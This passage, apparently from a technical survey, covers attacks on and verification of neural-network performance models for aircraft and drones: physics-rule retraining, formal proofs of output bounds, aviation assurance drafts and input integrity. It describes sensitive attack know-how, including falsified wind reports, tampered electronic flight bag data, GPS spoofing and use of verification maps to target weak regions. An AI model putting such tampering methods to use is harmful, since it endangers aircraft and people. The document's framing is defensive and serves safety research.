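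The reductions after retraining look much better than the ETS results for trajectory predictors. The violations used for the check came from flights that the team had kept out of retraining, so the network had not simply memorised them. But Ben Braiek and colleagues describe re-testing only the violations they had already found, not searching the retrained network for new ones. Retraining can remove old faults and introduce new ones at nearby inputs, so the 99% to 100% reduction for the anti-icing model is an upper limit on the improvement they showed.

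Outside aviation, *StablePDENet* (2026) addresses part of this problem. During training, it repeatedly searches for the permitted input change that makes a surrogate violate its governing equations most, then trains the surrogate on that change. The attack therefore adapts as the network changes, and developers need no table of correct outputs because the method checks outputs against the equations.

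### The price in accuracy

Retraining the angle-of-attack model on the violations found by the swarm doubled its error, while retraining it on the genetic algorithm's much smaller set reduced the error by 11%. Ben Braiek and colleagues conclude that the effect on accuracy depends on the size and quality of the set.

The form of the penalty may also have contributed. A flat response satisfies every rule about direction, so a network trained against tens of thousands of violations can reduce its penalty by responding less to every input. That would remove violations but raise the error, as happened with the swarm. The published results don't show whether the network's responses flattened, but it would be easy to check by measuring how much the predicted angle changes per knot before and after retraining.

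The Bombardier engineers were prepared to accept the larger error. They argued that a model with an average error of 1° that follows the physics across the flight envelope can be more useful than one with an average error of 0.5° that often doesn't. This makes sense because much of their work consists of what-if questions, such as how the angle changes if airspeed rises by 1%. A constant error of 1° doesn't affect the predicted change, but a model that slopes the wrong way predicts a fall where the angle will rise, even if it is more accurate on average. The engineers did ask for a manual control over the weight of the penalty, and the team added one.

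The argument is weaker for a drone planner deciding whether to approve a flight. The planner compares the flight's predicted energy use with the energy in the battery, so doubling the typical error from, say, 5 to 10 Wh affects every flight, whereas a wrong slope matters only under the conditions where it occurs. The argument applies better to a planner that compares routes or altitudes, because it, like the engineers, needs accurate differences between predictions.

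### Why the sparse model was fragile

The angle-of-attack model largely satisfied the invariance rule when its inputs changed slightly. In the anti-icing model, however, breaches of that rule made up a large share of all violations, even though the team had trained both networks with a standard penalty that favours smooth functions.

Ben Braiek and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the system and the amount of data. Splitting each input's range in half and counting the resulting boxes gives a rough measure of the difference in data. The angle-of-attack model has four inputs, which makes 16 boxes with an average of 84 recorded conditions in each. The anti-icing model has eight inputs, which makes 256 boxes for 90 conditions, so at least 166 boxes are empty. Ordinary training does nothing to stop the output from swinging up and down where there are no data.

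The team had already tried to fill some of the gaps with artificial points whose correct answers follow from physics. For instance, if the hot air has no pressure, the wing skin must be at the outside air temperature. (A drone manufacturer could do the same with the rule that twice the distance takes twice the energy in steady conditions.) The network still failed many tests. It also broke the rules more often when the skin temperature should have fallen than when it should have risen, probably because the skin was warm in most of the recorded flights. These errors are a particular problem for an anti-icing system because ice forms on cold skin.

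The invariance rule matters more for security than its minor place in the method suggests, because it limits the size of a model's response, while a rule about direction does not. Suppose each extra metre per second of headwind really raises energy use by 6 Wh. A network that adds 60 Wh still satisfies the rule that headwind must raise energy use, but a small false wind reading would cause a large error in its prediction. The invariance rule would catch this. It would also reject a correct model if the engineers set its tolerance below 6 Wh, so they need to know roughly what the true slope is before they can use the rule.

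### Correct physics with a false wind

A model can obey every physical rule and still give a dangerously wrong answer when someone falsifies the wind. In the earlier example, a false report of calm air cut the predicted energy from 67 to 44 Wh, even though the prediction used no neural network. The answer was correct for the reported wind, so checking the model cannot reveal the error.

In a hybrid model, which combines equations with a neural network, a false wind can pass directly through the equations into the output. Jarry and Olive, in *Generation of Vertical Profiles with Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, model the climb, cruise and descent of airliners. A network predicts how airspeed and flight path angle change, but the model calculates ground speed exactly, as airspeed minus headwind, and adds it up over time to get the distance flown. If the reported headwind is 20 knots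 too low, the model puts the aircraft 20 nautical miles too far along after an hour, even if the network makes no error.

This is also why enforcing physics avoids the contradiction in adversarial retraining, which pairs the same wind reading with different energies. Under a physics rule, a reported 4 m/s always means 4 m/s, so the model can stay fully sensitive to wind. However, the rule does not protect against the part of the error that the physics itself produces.

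Physics constraints can remove any further error that the network adds. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) describes this extra error in surrogates for physical simulations outside aviation. When both receive the same slightly altered input, the reference solver returns almost its original answer, but the surrogate's prediction becomes badly wrong. Physics constraints are a sensible response to that kind of failure.

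Adding an uncertainty estimate to a physics-based model could help detect strange inputs, but it would probably miss a false report of calm air. *A Hybrid PEM-GP Framework for Uncertainty-Aware System Identification of Quadcopters* (2026) combines a physics-based model of a small drone's motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty. High uncertainty could then trigger cautious control or a switch to another model. A Gaussian process typically becomes less certain far from its training data, where strange inputs would fall. But calm air is one of the most ordinary conditions a drone meets, so a false report of it would probably fall in the middle of that data, where the uncertainty is low.

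### When the physics is wrong or hard to write down

Rules work best when one input has one clear effect. The Bombardier engineers warned that large changes, or changes to several inputs at once, can produce combined effects that a simple rule misses, so the method applies its rules only near recorded conditions. The team left slats and flaps out of the anti-icing rules because moving them changes the airflow around the wing, which can make a sensor warmer or colder depending on where it sits.

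A headwind can reduce the energy a multirotor drone uses, because the drone usually needs less power at a moderate airspeed than in a hover or at high speed. If it holds a ground speed of 2 m/s while the headwind rises from zero to 5 m/s, its airspeed rises from 2 to 7 m/s, which can reduce its power draw. The flight takes just as long, so it uses less energy. The rule that a headwind always increases energy use is therefore false, although it holds for a drone cruising at a fixed airspeed of 15 m/s. Temperature has opposing effects, because warm air is thinner and makes the rotors work harder, while a cold battery delivers less energy. A developer who enforces the wrong rule makes the model worse, and a mathematical proof that the model follows the rule would only confirm that it contains the error.

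Exact equations can also mislead if they contain a wrong constant. In a physics-informed neural network, the training loss includes how far the network's output departs from the governing equations. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained such networks with deliberately altered constants. One case was the flow in a box under a sliding lid, which depends on the Reynolds number, a measure of a fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity. When a network was trained with a Reynolds number of 800 instead of the intended 400, its predicted flow differed by 71%. Some of that is ordinary variation between training runs, since changing the number by only 5% gave a 32% difference. The loss did not reveal the error, as it was slightly lower for this network (0.0071) than for the correctly trained one (0.0088).

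This is poisoning or misconfiguration rather than a false weather report. The drone equivalent would be training an energy model with the drag of a different payload. As a remedy, McShannon and Dietrich recalculate the trained network's loss for a range of values of the constant and see where the loss is lowest. With an intended Reynolds number of 100, the minimum fell between 100 and 105 for correctly trained networks and between 145 and 155 for networks trained at 150. The check needs no outside data, but someone has to suspect which constant is wrong.

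### Physics-informed and hybrid drone models

Drone research since 2025 gives a fair idea of what physics adds under unfamiliar conditions, though most of it concerns models of flight dynamics, not energy. The most relevant study, *PI-WAN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trained a network to predict a quadrotor's acceleration in simulated wind, adding a penalty to the loss when predictions differed from a simple physical model. It trained the network on five flight patterns and tested it on two others.

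The physics penalty reduced the error from 0.68 to 0.48 m/s² on one unfamiliar pattern and from 0.48 to 0.20 m/s² on the other. It made the error two to five times larger on the five familiar patterns, but those errors were still far smaller than the errors on the unfamiliar patterns. When a real quadrotor flew beside a fan, it strayed 28% less from its path with a controller that used the network than with one that used the simple model alone.

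That simple model includes only thrust and gravity, not drag or wind, so the penalty probably helps more by restraining wild predictions than by teaching the network aerodynamics. The network infers the effect of the wind from the drone's recent attitude, velocity and control commands, not from a wind reading. A false weather report therefore can't affect it, and an attacker would have to falsify the flight sensors. This may protect a drone in flight better than the physics penalty does, but it doesn't help before take-off, when there is no flight history and a planner has to rely on the forecast.

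Hybrids that add a learned correction to a physical model show a similar pattern. In *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026), the correction reduced a real quadrotor's position error by 31% on ordinary test flights and by 18% on flights unlike the training data. It is good that the correction still helped on unfamiliar flights, because the model may receive unusual inputs.

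A physical model alone is often not a good fallback. In *NanoBench* (2026), a set of tests for very small quadrotors, the physical model's position error grew from 0.3 mm after a hundredth of a second to 636 mm after half a second, more than twice the error of naive extrapolation. A hybrid of physical and learned models had the lowest error over the whole prediction.

The quality of the physical model also matters. *Physics-guided residual learning for phase-aware UAV trajectory prediction in urban environments* (2026) reports that a hybrid trajectory predictor beat both its physical model and a plain LSTM on real drone flights. The hybrid was weakest at take-off, and its simplified physics may account for part of the remaining error. In *Exploring Efficient Quantification of Modeling Uncertainties with Differentiable Physics-Informed Machine Learning Architectures* (2025), networks for a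 small fixed-wing aircraft that included partial physics were about as accurate as networks that used data alone, or slightly less accurate. One suspected reason is that the physical model predicted propeller thrust poorly.

Some studies do add random disturbances during training. Inbaraj and Chen, in *Physics-Informed Neural Models for Uncertain Trajectory Prediction in Urban Air Mobility*, trained a predictor for electric vertical take-off aircraft with random perturbations, and reported better accuracy and robustness than conventional networks on simulated NASA flights. Predicting fuel use in crewed aircraft is much closer to predicting a drone's energy use than trajectory prediction is. Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization properties of deep learning*, found that a form of training with noise helped a network predict fuel flow for aircraft types that were not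 in its training data. They also describe a 2021 model by Uzun and colleagues that uses a physics-based loss to make fuel predictions more robust to changes in parameters. As the wind-power attacks showed, robustness to random noise is no evidence that a network can resist an attack.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) observes that research combining physics-informed learning with adversarial methods has mostly used them to improve accuracy, not to study malicious inputs. Work on drone models under attack has taken a statistical approach. Xu and colleagues estimate how strongly an input has been perturbed and choose a suitable correction model. This method cut prediction errors under attack by about 80%.

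In a hybrid energy planner, the physical prediction and the learned correction are separate numbers, so a developer can add a simple safeguard by limiting the correction to, say, 10% of the physical prediction. No input can then make the network add more error than that. Given the false report of calm air, such a planner would still predict between 40 and 49 Wh for the flight that needs 67 Wh.

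## The view that only proven bounds on the output are enough

Researchers at Airbus, at ANITI (an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse) and at several universities want proof that a network's output will stay within a limit for every input in a stated region, much like the cap on a hybrid planner's learned correction. They want a proof because a cleverer search may always find a failure that the last one missed. Ducoffe starts from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In the wind-power attacks, for example, tests with random noise missed the weakness that a gradient attack found.

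Airbus already uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour, to look for faults such as arithmetic overflow in critical control software, but applying them to neural networks is new.

### Stability and monotony

Two properties matter most for a flight-performance model. The first is local stability. Take an input x and a tolerance εᵢ for each of its components, and let B be the box of all inputs x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ. The network f is locally stable at x if, for every x′ in B,

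δ₁ ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ δ₂

where engineers choose the lower limit δ₁ and the upper limit δ₂. Unlike a single threshold δ, the two limits can differ in size, so a planner can be stricter about the dangerous direction.

The second property is monotony. Choose the inputs that ought to push the output up, such as landing speed for a braking distance. The network is monotone in those inputs over a region R if, for any x and x′ in R that agree on all the other inputs,

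xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every chosen i  implies  f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Ben Braiek and colleagues searched for breaches of very similar rules, whereas a proof has to cover every pair of inputs in the region.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotony on an arbitrary trained network is computationally as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply. Monotony looks harder to check than stability because it compares two free inputs, but one can place two copies of the network side by side and subtract one output from the other. The check then asks whether this difference can ever have the wrong sign, which is again a question about the range of a single output.

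### A small network worked by hand

Suppose a network takes the headwind x in m/s and predicts an energy y in watt-hours:

y = 10 + 2·ReLU(x − 5) + 2·ReLU(5 − x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. What values can y take when x lies between 4 and 6?

Interval propagation bounds the output by computing the range of values at each layer in turn. Both x − 5 and 5 − x range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU output ranges from 0 to 1, and the computed range for y is 10 to 10 + 2 + 2 = 14. The true range is 10 to 12. The computed upper bound is too high because the method treats the two ReLU outputs as independent, although they can never both be 1.

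Splitting the range at x = 5 fixes this. Between 4 and 5, the first ReLU is always 0 and the second runs from 0 to 1, so the output ranges from 10 to 12. Between 5 and 6, the second ReLU is always 0 and the first runs from 0 to 1, which gives the same output range.

Linear relaxation reaches the same bound without a split, because it bounds values inside the network with linear functions of x instead of fixed ranges. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Therefore ReLU(x − 5) ≤ (x − 4)/2 and ReLU(5 − x) ≤ (6 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1 for every x, so y can't exceed 12. The widely used method CROWN works this way, though its bounds are usually somewhat loose on larger networks.

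An exact answer requires a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which gives every ReLU an on/off variable a. If h is the value entering the ReLU, l and u are its lowest and highest possible values, and z is the output, the program contains the constraints

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ h,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ h − l·(1 − a)

These constraints force z to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal h when a = 1. The solver then looks for an input and a setting of the switches that break the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. For this network, it would find no input with y above 12, but it would find a violation of monotonicity, because the predicted energy falls by 2 Wh, from y(4) = 12 to y(5) = 10, as the headwind rises.

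Interval propagation and linear relaxation are incomplete methods. They prove that the output stays within the permitted limits if their bound does, but otherwise leave the question open. With a limit of 13 Wh, the interval bound of 14 Wh would not show whether the output can exceed the limit. A complete method such as MILP always ends in a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as networks grow.

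The exact approach also depends on ReLU being made of straight pieces. Ducoffe notes that developers who use SCADE, a toolset for safety-critical software, often choose a smooth S-shaped function called softsign. Few complete methods can handle softsign, so bounds are the practical option for these networks. In *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, Meyer (2021) computes bounds for any activation function whose slope is limited.

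### Over-estimating a braking distance

Airbus's main example is its braking-distance network, which is safe when it predicts a distance at least as long as the reference model's. After ordinary training, the network often predicted shorter distances, so the Airbus researchers shifted its predictions upwards.

*A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* describes a network that was run on 181,000 calibration samples to find its largest under-estimate. That amount was then added to every prediction, so the shifted network never under-estimates on those samples. For new samples, the paper uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the true rate of under-estimates by the observed rate plus a small remainder. An ordinary bound would be invalid because the shift was chosen using the same data, so the paper derives one that holds for all possible shifts at once.

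The resulting probability of under-estimating is at most 4 in 10,000, with a one-in-a-billion risk that unlucky calibration samples made this bound wrong. A rough check suggests that the figure is sensible. If the true rate were ε and the shift had been fixed in advance, the chance of seeing no under-estimate in 181,000 samples would be about e^(−181,000ε), which falls to one in a billion when ε is about 1.1 in 10,000. The published bound is three or four times looser, which is reasonable because the shift was chosen after seeing the samples.

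The drop in accuracy is larger. The mean squared error rose from 5.3 to 94 after shifting, so the typical error grew about fourfold. Keeping it to 94 required a loss function that adds an estimate of the eventual shift to the training error. This teaches the network to avoid a single large under-estimate, which would raise every other prediction. Two other loss functions gave mean squared errors of 112 and 142 after shifting.

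A method from Gauffriau and colleagues gives a bound that holds with certainty rather than with high probability, provided that the reference model is monotone. It trains a monotone network on what they call majoring points. For example, in the linear planner used earlier, a flight at a pressure of 100 kPa needs 114 Wh against a 4 m/s headwind and 120 Wh against 5 m/s. Suppose the network must predict at least 120 Wh at 4 m/s. Both functions rise with headwind, so between 4 and 5 m/s the network predicts at least 120 Wh and the reference model at most 120 Wh. The network therefore can't under-estimate the reference model anywhere in that range.

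The guarantee leads to an over-estimate of 6 Wh or more at 4 m/s, which more closely spaced points would reduce. On Airbus's industrial data, the guarantee raised the root-mean-square error to 446, compared with 3.3 for ordinary training and 303 for an ordinary network trained with 300 added to every distance.

### Measuring where monotony fails

Over-estimation is defined by comparing the network with its reference, while monotonicity is a property of the network alone. A violation of monotonicity matters for safety even if the average error is small, because a braking model that predicts a shorter stop at a higher speed can lead a crew to land when they shouldn't.

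MILP has been used to check monotonicity since at least *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), which also uses the check in training. Ducoffe, Guillaume Vidot and colleagues extended the idea to the braking surrogate, which has both discrete and continuous inputs. Earlier methods relied on the network's gradient, which is undefined for discrete inputs.

*Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022) calculates lower and upper bounds on the volume of input space where monotony fails, rather than just a pass or fail. In the worked example, such bounds can arise if the range from 4 to 6 m/s is divided into thirds. The output falls throughout the first third, falls in part of the second, and only rises in the last. Monotony therefore fails on at least one third of the range and at most two thirds, and smaller pieces would bring both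 bounds closer to the true value of one half. The braking-distance analysis took under ten hours on a laptop, which is slow for a planner but acceptable for a check that a developer runs once per model.

An engineer can use this output to fall back on another model in the regions where monotonicity may fail, but it is equally useful to an attacker choosing which regions to target.

Later work on the same surrogate uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on simple sets that contain all its possible values. Interval propagation is the simplest case. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial given at Airbus, combines several kinds of set and compares their strengths. A hypersafety property, such as monotonicity, involves two or more runs of the network.

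### The aircraft-stress surrogate

The best evidence on how much effort it takes to prove such bounds comes from the 2024 study by Ducoffe and colleagues. Their network predicts 81 stress values in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, to help Airbus decide when parts need maintenance. It is a research prototype with two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units each and about 77,000 parameters.

The stability requirement allows all loads to vary at once, each by up to 5%. Each predicted stress may then change by at most 5%, or by at most 1 unit if the original prediction is 10 or less. If any of the 81 outputs exceeds its limit, the input point fails. Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling, but the allowed loads form a 216-dimensional box with about 10⁶⁵ corners, so samples cover almost none of it.

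The team checked 1,000 test points in three steps. They used a gradient attack to search for failures, then CROWN to try to prove the surviving points stable, and finally an MILP solver on the points still undecided. The table shows the results for two versions of the network, one trained for 2 passes through the data and one for 500.

| Result | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the attack found a failure | 442 | 448 |
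| Points that CROWN proved stable | 554 | 529 |
| Points that only MILP proved stable | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for MILP alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The pipeline settled every point in minutes on an ordinary desktop or laptop chip, and about 55% of the points were stable. Longer training didn't help and made the proofs slower.

The attack found every unstable point that the exact method found, so an engineer who ran only the attack would have classified all 1,000 points correctly. This weakens the case for requiring proof. But only the proof showed that the attack had missed nothing, and Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need stronger attacks.

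The unstable points also may not be faults. If two loads contribute +60 and −40 to a stress of 20, raising the first by 5% and shrinking the second by 5% changes the stress to 63 − 38 = 25, a rise of 25%. Even a perfect model would therefore fail the requirement. The same problem arises in the drone example. When the headwind is above about 7 m/s, increasing it by 5% raises the energy needed by more than 5%, even with no network involved. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits.

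A percentage tolerance would be a particularly bad choice for wind, because five per cent of a reported 0 m/s is 0 m/s. The box around a false report of calm air would then contain only calm air, so a drone planner needs tolerances in metres per second.

### Training a network to be stable

Since ordinary training leaves so many points unstable, Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes ways to build stability in. One is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant K, the steepest response that it can have to any input change:

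|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

Developers enforce this by restricting the weights in each layer, because multiplying the layers' individual limits gives a limit for the whole network. The product is often higher than the network's true maximum slope. In the small network above, the first layer has a limit of 1 and the second a limit of 4, so the calculated K is 4 Wh per m/s, although the true slope never exceeds 2.

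For a weather input, setting K below the real slope also brings the loss of accuracy that retraining can cause. A limit slightly above the real slope would still be valuable, because it would exclude responses that are far too steep, which a rule about direction alone allows.

Certified training runs the verifier during training. At each step, the software calculates upper and lower bounds on the output over the whole box of permitted inputs, and adds a penalty if those bounds leave the permitted range. This lowers a bound on the damage from every false input in the box, whereas adversarial retraining lowers the damage from the false inputs that the attack found. The gains so far are modest. Ducoffe used a separate network for each of the five most troublesome stress outputs and reports a drop of 5–10% in their fooling rates.

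A third approach is an improved form of adversarial retraining. When an attacked input pushes the prediction outside the stability limits, the training target becomes the nearest limit instead of the original answer. This avoids much of the contradiction in ordinary retraining because the network may still respond to the wind, as long as the response stays within the limits. The method does no harm if engineers have set the limits wide enough to allow physically correct responses.

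### What a proof leaves to the attacker

The braking-distance guarantee of 4 in 10,000 holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration data, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If one input in 2,500 produces an under-estimate, an honest operator might meet it once in 2,500 flights, whereas an attacker who finds it can send it on every flight. Ducoffe acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the choice of distribution and adds that certification authorities want the operating domain over-approximated. Even with a broad distribution, the guarantee only limits how often under-estimates occur when inputs are drawn from that distribution.

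A worst-case proof doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only the region of inputs it specifies. A network that is provably stable for wind errors of 1 m/s may be unstable at 5 m/s. The 1,000 proofs in the stress study cover none of the inputs between the test points.

Tiling the whole domain with boxes is possible when there are few inputs. For collision-avoidance networks, Ducoffe reports checking 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. Incomplete methods took 7 to 15 minutes per network and proved 70–84% of the boxes safe, while complete verification took 4 to 198 hours. The same spacing in six dimensions would need about 90 billion boxes.

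Models with large inputs are hard to verify, even around a single input. Kouvaros and colleagues tested an image classifier from Boeing with about 100,000 neurons. At the smallest tolerance, they proved it robust on all 20 test images, taking about 40 minutes per image on average. With a tolerance ten times larger, 12 of the 20 were still undecided after two hours. A planner that reads tens of thousands of wind values from a map would be similarly hard to verify, and the wind-power attacks suggest that such models most need a proof.

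The same team's second example is closer to a spoofed sensor. A small Boeing network with eight inputs predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with another vehicle. Kouvaros and colleagues changed one input at a time in 50 cases where the network had correctly predicted a collision. Changing the other vehicle's speed could change the prediction in three cases, and changing any other input could do so in one. Each check took less than a second. They explain the speed result by noting that a slower vehicle might not be in the way, in which case the new prediction would be correct.

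Proofs therefore share the main limit of physics rules, which is that they cannot show whether the input is true. A network that provably stays within 1 Wh of the correct equation will predict between 43 and 45 Wh for the flight that needs 67 Wh if it receives the false report of calm air. Even if its maker has shifted every prediction up by 9 Wh, it will predict at most 54 Wh.

Proofs also have practical limits. Ducoffe warns of bugs in existing solvers, and that nothing guarantees a proven property still holds after developers convert the network into embedded code. An operator should probably treat a proof as very strong evidence about the network and check the installed software separately.

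### Planning for the worst input within tolerance

A planner can turn an output bound into protection against false inputs if it stops treating the reported wind as exact. Let τ be the largest error that the operator believes the report could contain. The planner then budgets for

E_plan = max f(x′) over all x′ within τ of the reported input

If the true conditions lie within τ of the reported ones, they are among the inputs x′, so the planned energy is at least what the model would have predicted from the true conditions. Adding the model's largest underestimate also covers the model's error. The shifted surrogates and the stability proofs each supply one of these two terms.

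For the drone with the false report of calm air, a tolerance of 2 m/s gives a planned energy of 51 Wh, which is still too low. A tolerance of 5 m/s gives 67 Wh, which is enough for the flight. But with that tolerance, the planner reserves more energy than the flight needs whenever the wind report is accurate. In calm air, it sets aside 67 Wh for a flight that needs 44 Wh. If the report correctly gives a 5 m/s headwind, the planner has to allow for 10 m/s, which takes 133 Wh, twice the energy that the flight will use.

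If the model's output provably rises with headwind and falls with air pressure, the worst case in the box is the corner with the strongest headwind and the lowest pressure, and the planner can find it by running the network once. A multirotor at low speed may break that rule for physical reasons, and the planner then needs a calculated bound instead. CROWN took 3.3 seconds to process all 1,000 points in the stress study, or about 3 milliseconds each, so a planner could calculate a bound before every take-off. A proof that covers only one point would be enough, because that point would be the flight in question. A loose bound errs on the safe side. For the small network above, interval propagation would make the planner allow for 14 Wh instead of 12.

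The attacker must then move the report more than τ from the truth instead of finding a weakness in the network. Nobody can determine how hard that is by analysing the network, because τ depends on the sensors, the weather service and the checks between them.

### What aviation assurance documents ask for

The main technical standard for learned aviation software, a joint project of SAE International and EUROCAE, is still unpublished. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes its seventh draft. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes functions above level C, the third most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels. The two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December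 2026.

The first issue leaves information security out of scope, so it won't cover deliberate attacks. It treats supporting hardware, including sensors and data links, as "random hardware", which presumably means parts that fail by chance, unlike a spoofed wind sensor. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on information security for AI-based systems, which is also a draft and has the same target date.

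The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has two strands of work, one of which is guidance published as a concept paper. The latest final version, Issue 2 from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue that adds advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. This is much closer to a drone whose software approves its own flights. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

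Rulemaking is also under way. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include resistance to inputs designed to mislead a model, so the final specifications should address deliberate attacks in some form. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work name manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected, and list the EU's aviation information-security regulation among the related rules.

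In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) calls for evidence of robustness across the declared operating domain and suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect cyber threats after deployment. It also proposes that approved organisations qualify an AI tool if they rely on its output for a safety-related activity without independently verifying it. A learned energy model used to decide whether a drone may take off would fit that description.

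Proof has some official support as a source of this evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess stability and robustness for some of the objectives in Issue 2, though it recommends no particular tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but gives no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. So a developer can offer a proof but can't yet know whether an authority will want one.

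Much of this may not apply to small drones. Many in Europe fly without a certified design, under rules that depend mainly on the risk of the operation. A certification standard would affect their planning software only if an authority, a customer or an insurer asked for it.

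## The view that the inputs, not the model, need protecting

Planning for the worst wind within τ of the reported value requires some reason to believe that the report is off by no more than τ. Drone-cybersecurity researchers try to provide that reason by making false data hard to deliver and easy to notice, whichever model receives it. In *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) recommend that weather and wind providers sign and timestamp their data, and that planning software compare data from several providers.

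The argument for protecting the inputs is that an exact equation and a perfect neural network are equally wrong when given the same false wind reading, and only a correct reading removes that error completely. Trustworthy data also protect the navigation software and the controller, which improving the energy model cannot do.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI weather forecasting. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, they argue that forecasters should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust the data sources.

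### Correct calculations on falsified data

The best demonstration comes from airliners, whose pilots calculate take-off and landing performance with software called an electronic flight bag. The security company Pen Test Partners examined a version from Navblue, part of Airbus, and found that it kept its performance data in plain text and did not check the files for changes. Pen Test Partners' *Airbus Navblue Flysmart LPC-NG issues* (2024) describes what happened when the testers changed the files.

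In the landing test, the testers swapped the data for "good" and "medium" braking. For a wet runway in St Martin, the software then gave a landing distance of 1,878 m, which was 338 m too short. The correct distance was longer than the available runway. In a take-off test for London Heathrow, they added 1,000 m to the recorded runway length and deleted the obstacles. At the same engine setting, the calculated margin for stopping after an abandoned take-off rose from 38 m to 1,649 m. The testers changed only the data, and the fault did not depend on a neural network.

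An attacker would need access to the device, though perhaps only for a few seconds. Airbus argued that crews calculate performance on two devices, so an attacker would have to change both in the same way. Pen Test Partners replied that airlines may fly many aircraft with only one working device, and that some of the changes would not be visible to pilots. Airbus fixed the problem within two weeks of EASA intervening, about three years after the first report.

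*Hacking Electronic Flight Bags. Airbus NAVBLUE Flysmart+ Manager* (Munro, 2024) describes a flaw in another Airbus app. Its developers had switched off a protection that forces encrypted connections, so the testers could read performance data as the app downloaded it. Munro says tampering was possible but does not report testing it, and Airbus has since fixed this app too. EASA's *Have you ever thought about who is responsible for the EFB security?* retells the case. The question in its title also applies to drones, because the aircraft, the planning software and the weather data may come from three different companies.

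Pen Test Partners recommends cryptographic protection for the files, such as a digital signature. A plain checksum is not enough, because whoever changes a file can calculate a new checksum, whereas forging a signature requires a secret key. For a learned model, the files to sign include the network's weights, because an attacker who can replace them can change the model's predictions without falsifying the wind data.

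### Where each input comes from

*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers, GPS receivers and barometers as a drone's common sensors. The list includes no sensors for wind, air temperature or payload mass. A planner usually gets these values from a weather service, a ground station or manual entry, so an attacker may be able to falsify them without going near the aircraft.

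Most published attacks target position. Counterfeit satellite signals can make a GPS receiver report a false position and ground speed. *A Survey of Security in UAVs and FANETs* (2023) credits the University of Texas with presenting the first such attack on a drone in 2012. A crude attack makes the position jump, which is easy to notice. A subtle one starts from the true position and shifts it slowly. A camera that tracks the ground provides an independent estimate to check GPS against. *Fast, Reliable, and Secure Drone Communication* (2021) describes a test on a DJI Phantom 4 in which camera and inertial data were used together to detect GPS spoofing within 250 milliseconds.

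An attacker can also change the position data after the drone has measured it. In *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*, Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues intercepted the wireless link between a small real drone and its controller. By altering messages in both directions, they moved the drone about a foot off course in a ten-foot test area.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Sharifi and colleagues cite experiments in which sound changed the sensors' readings. An energy planner seldom uses these readings directly, but the drone's estimates of position and speed depend on them.

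The evidence that the remaining on-board inputs can be falsified is mostly indirect. Many drones exchange data using MAVLink, an unencrypted message format in which signing is optional. An attacker who can rewrite a position message could presumably rewrite a battery or temperature message too, but attack research has concentrated on position and motion.

| Input | Usual source | Evidence that someone can falsify it | Independent check |
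|---|---|---|---|
| Position and ground speed | Satellite receiver | Tests on real drones | Camera, inertial sensors |
| Inertial data | Accelerometers and gyroscopes | Laboratory tests on real sensors | Satellite receiver, camera |
| Pressure altitude | Barometer | Part of a published attack design | Satellite altitude, known height of the take-off site |
| Airspeed | Airspeed sensor, or an estimate from the drone's tilt | Inferred from access to the data link | Ground speed combined with measured wind |
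| Air temperature | Thermometer or weather service | Inferred from access to the data link | Nearby weather station |
| Battery charge | Electronics in the battery | Inferred from access to the data link | Voltage under load, charge drawn since full |
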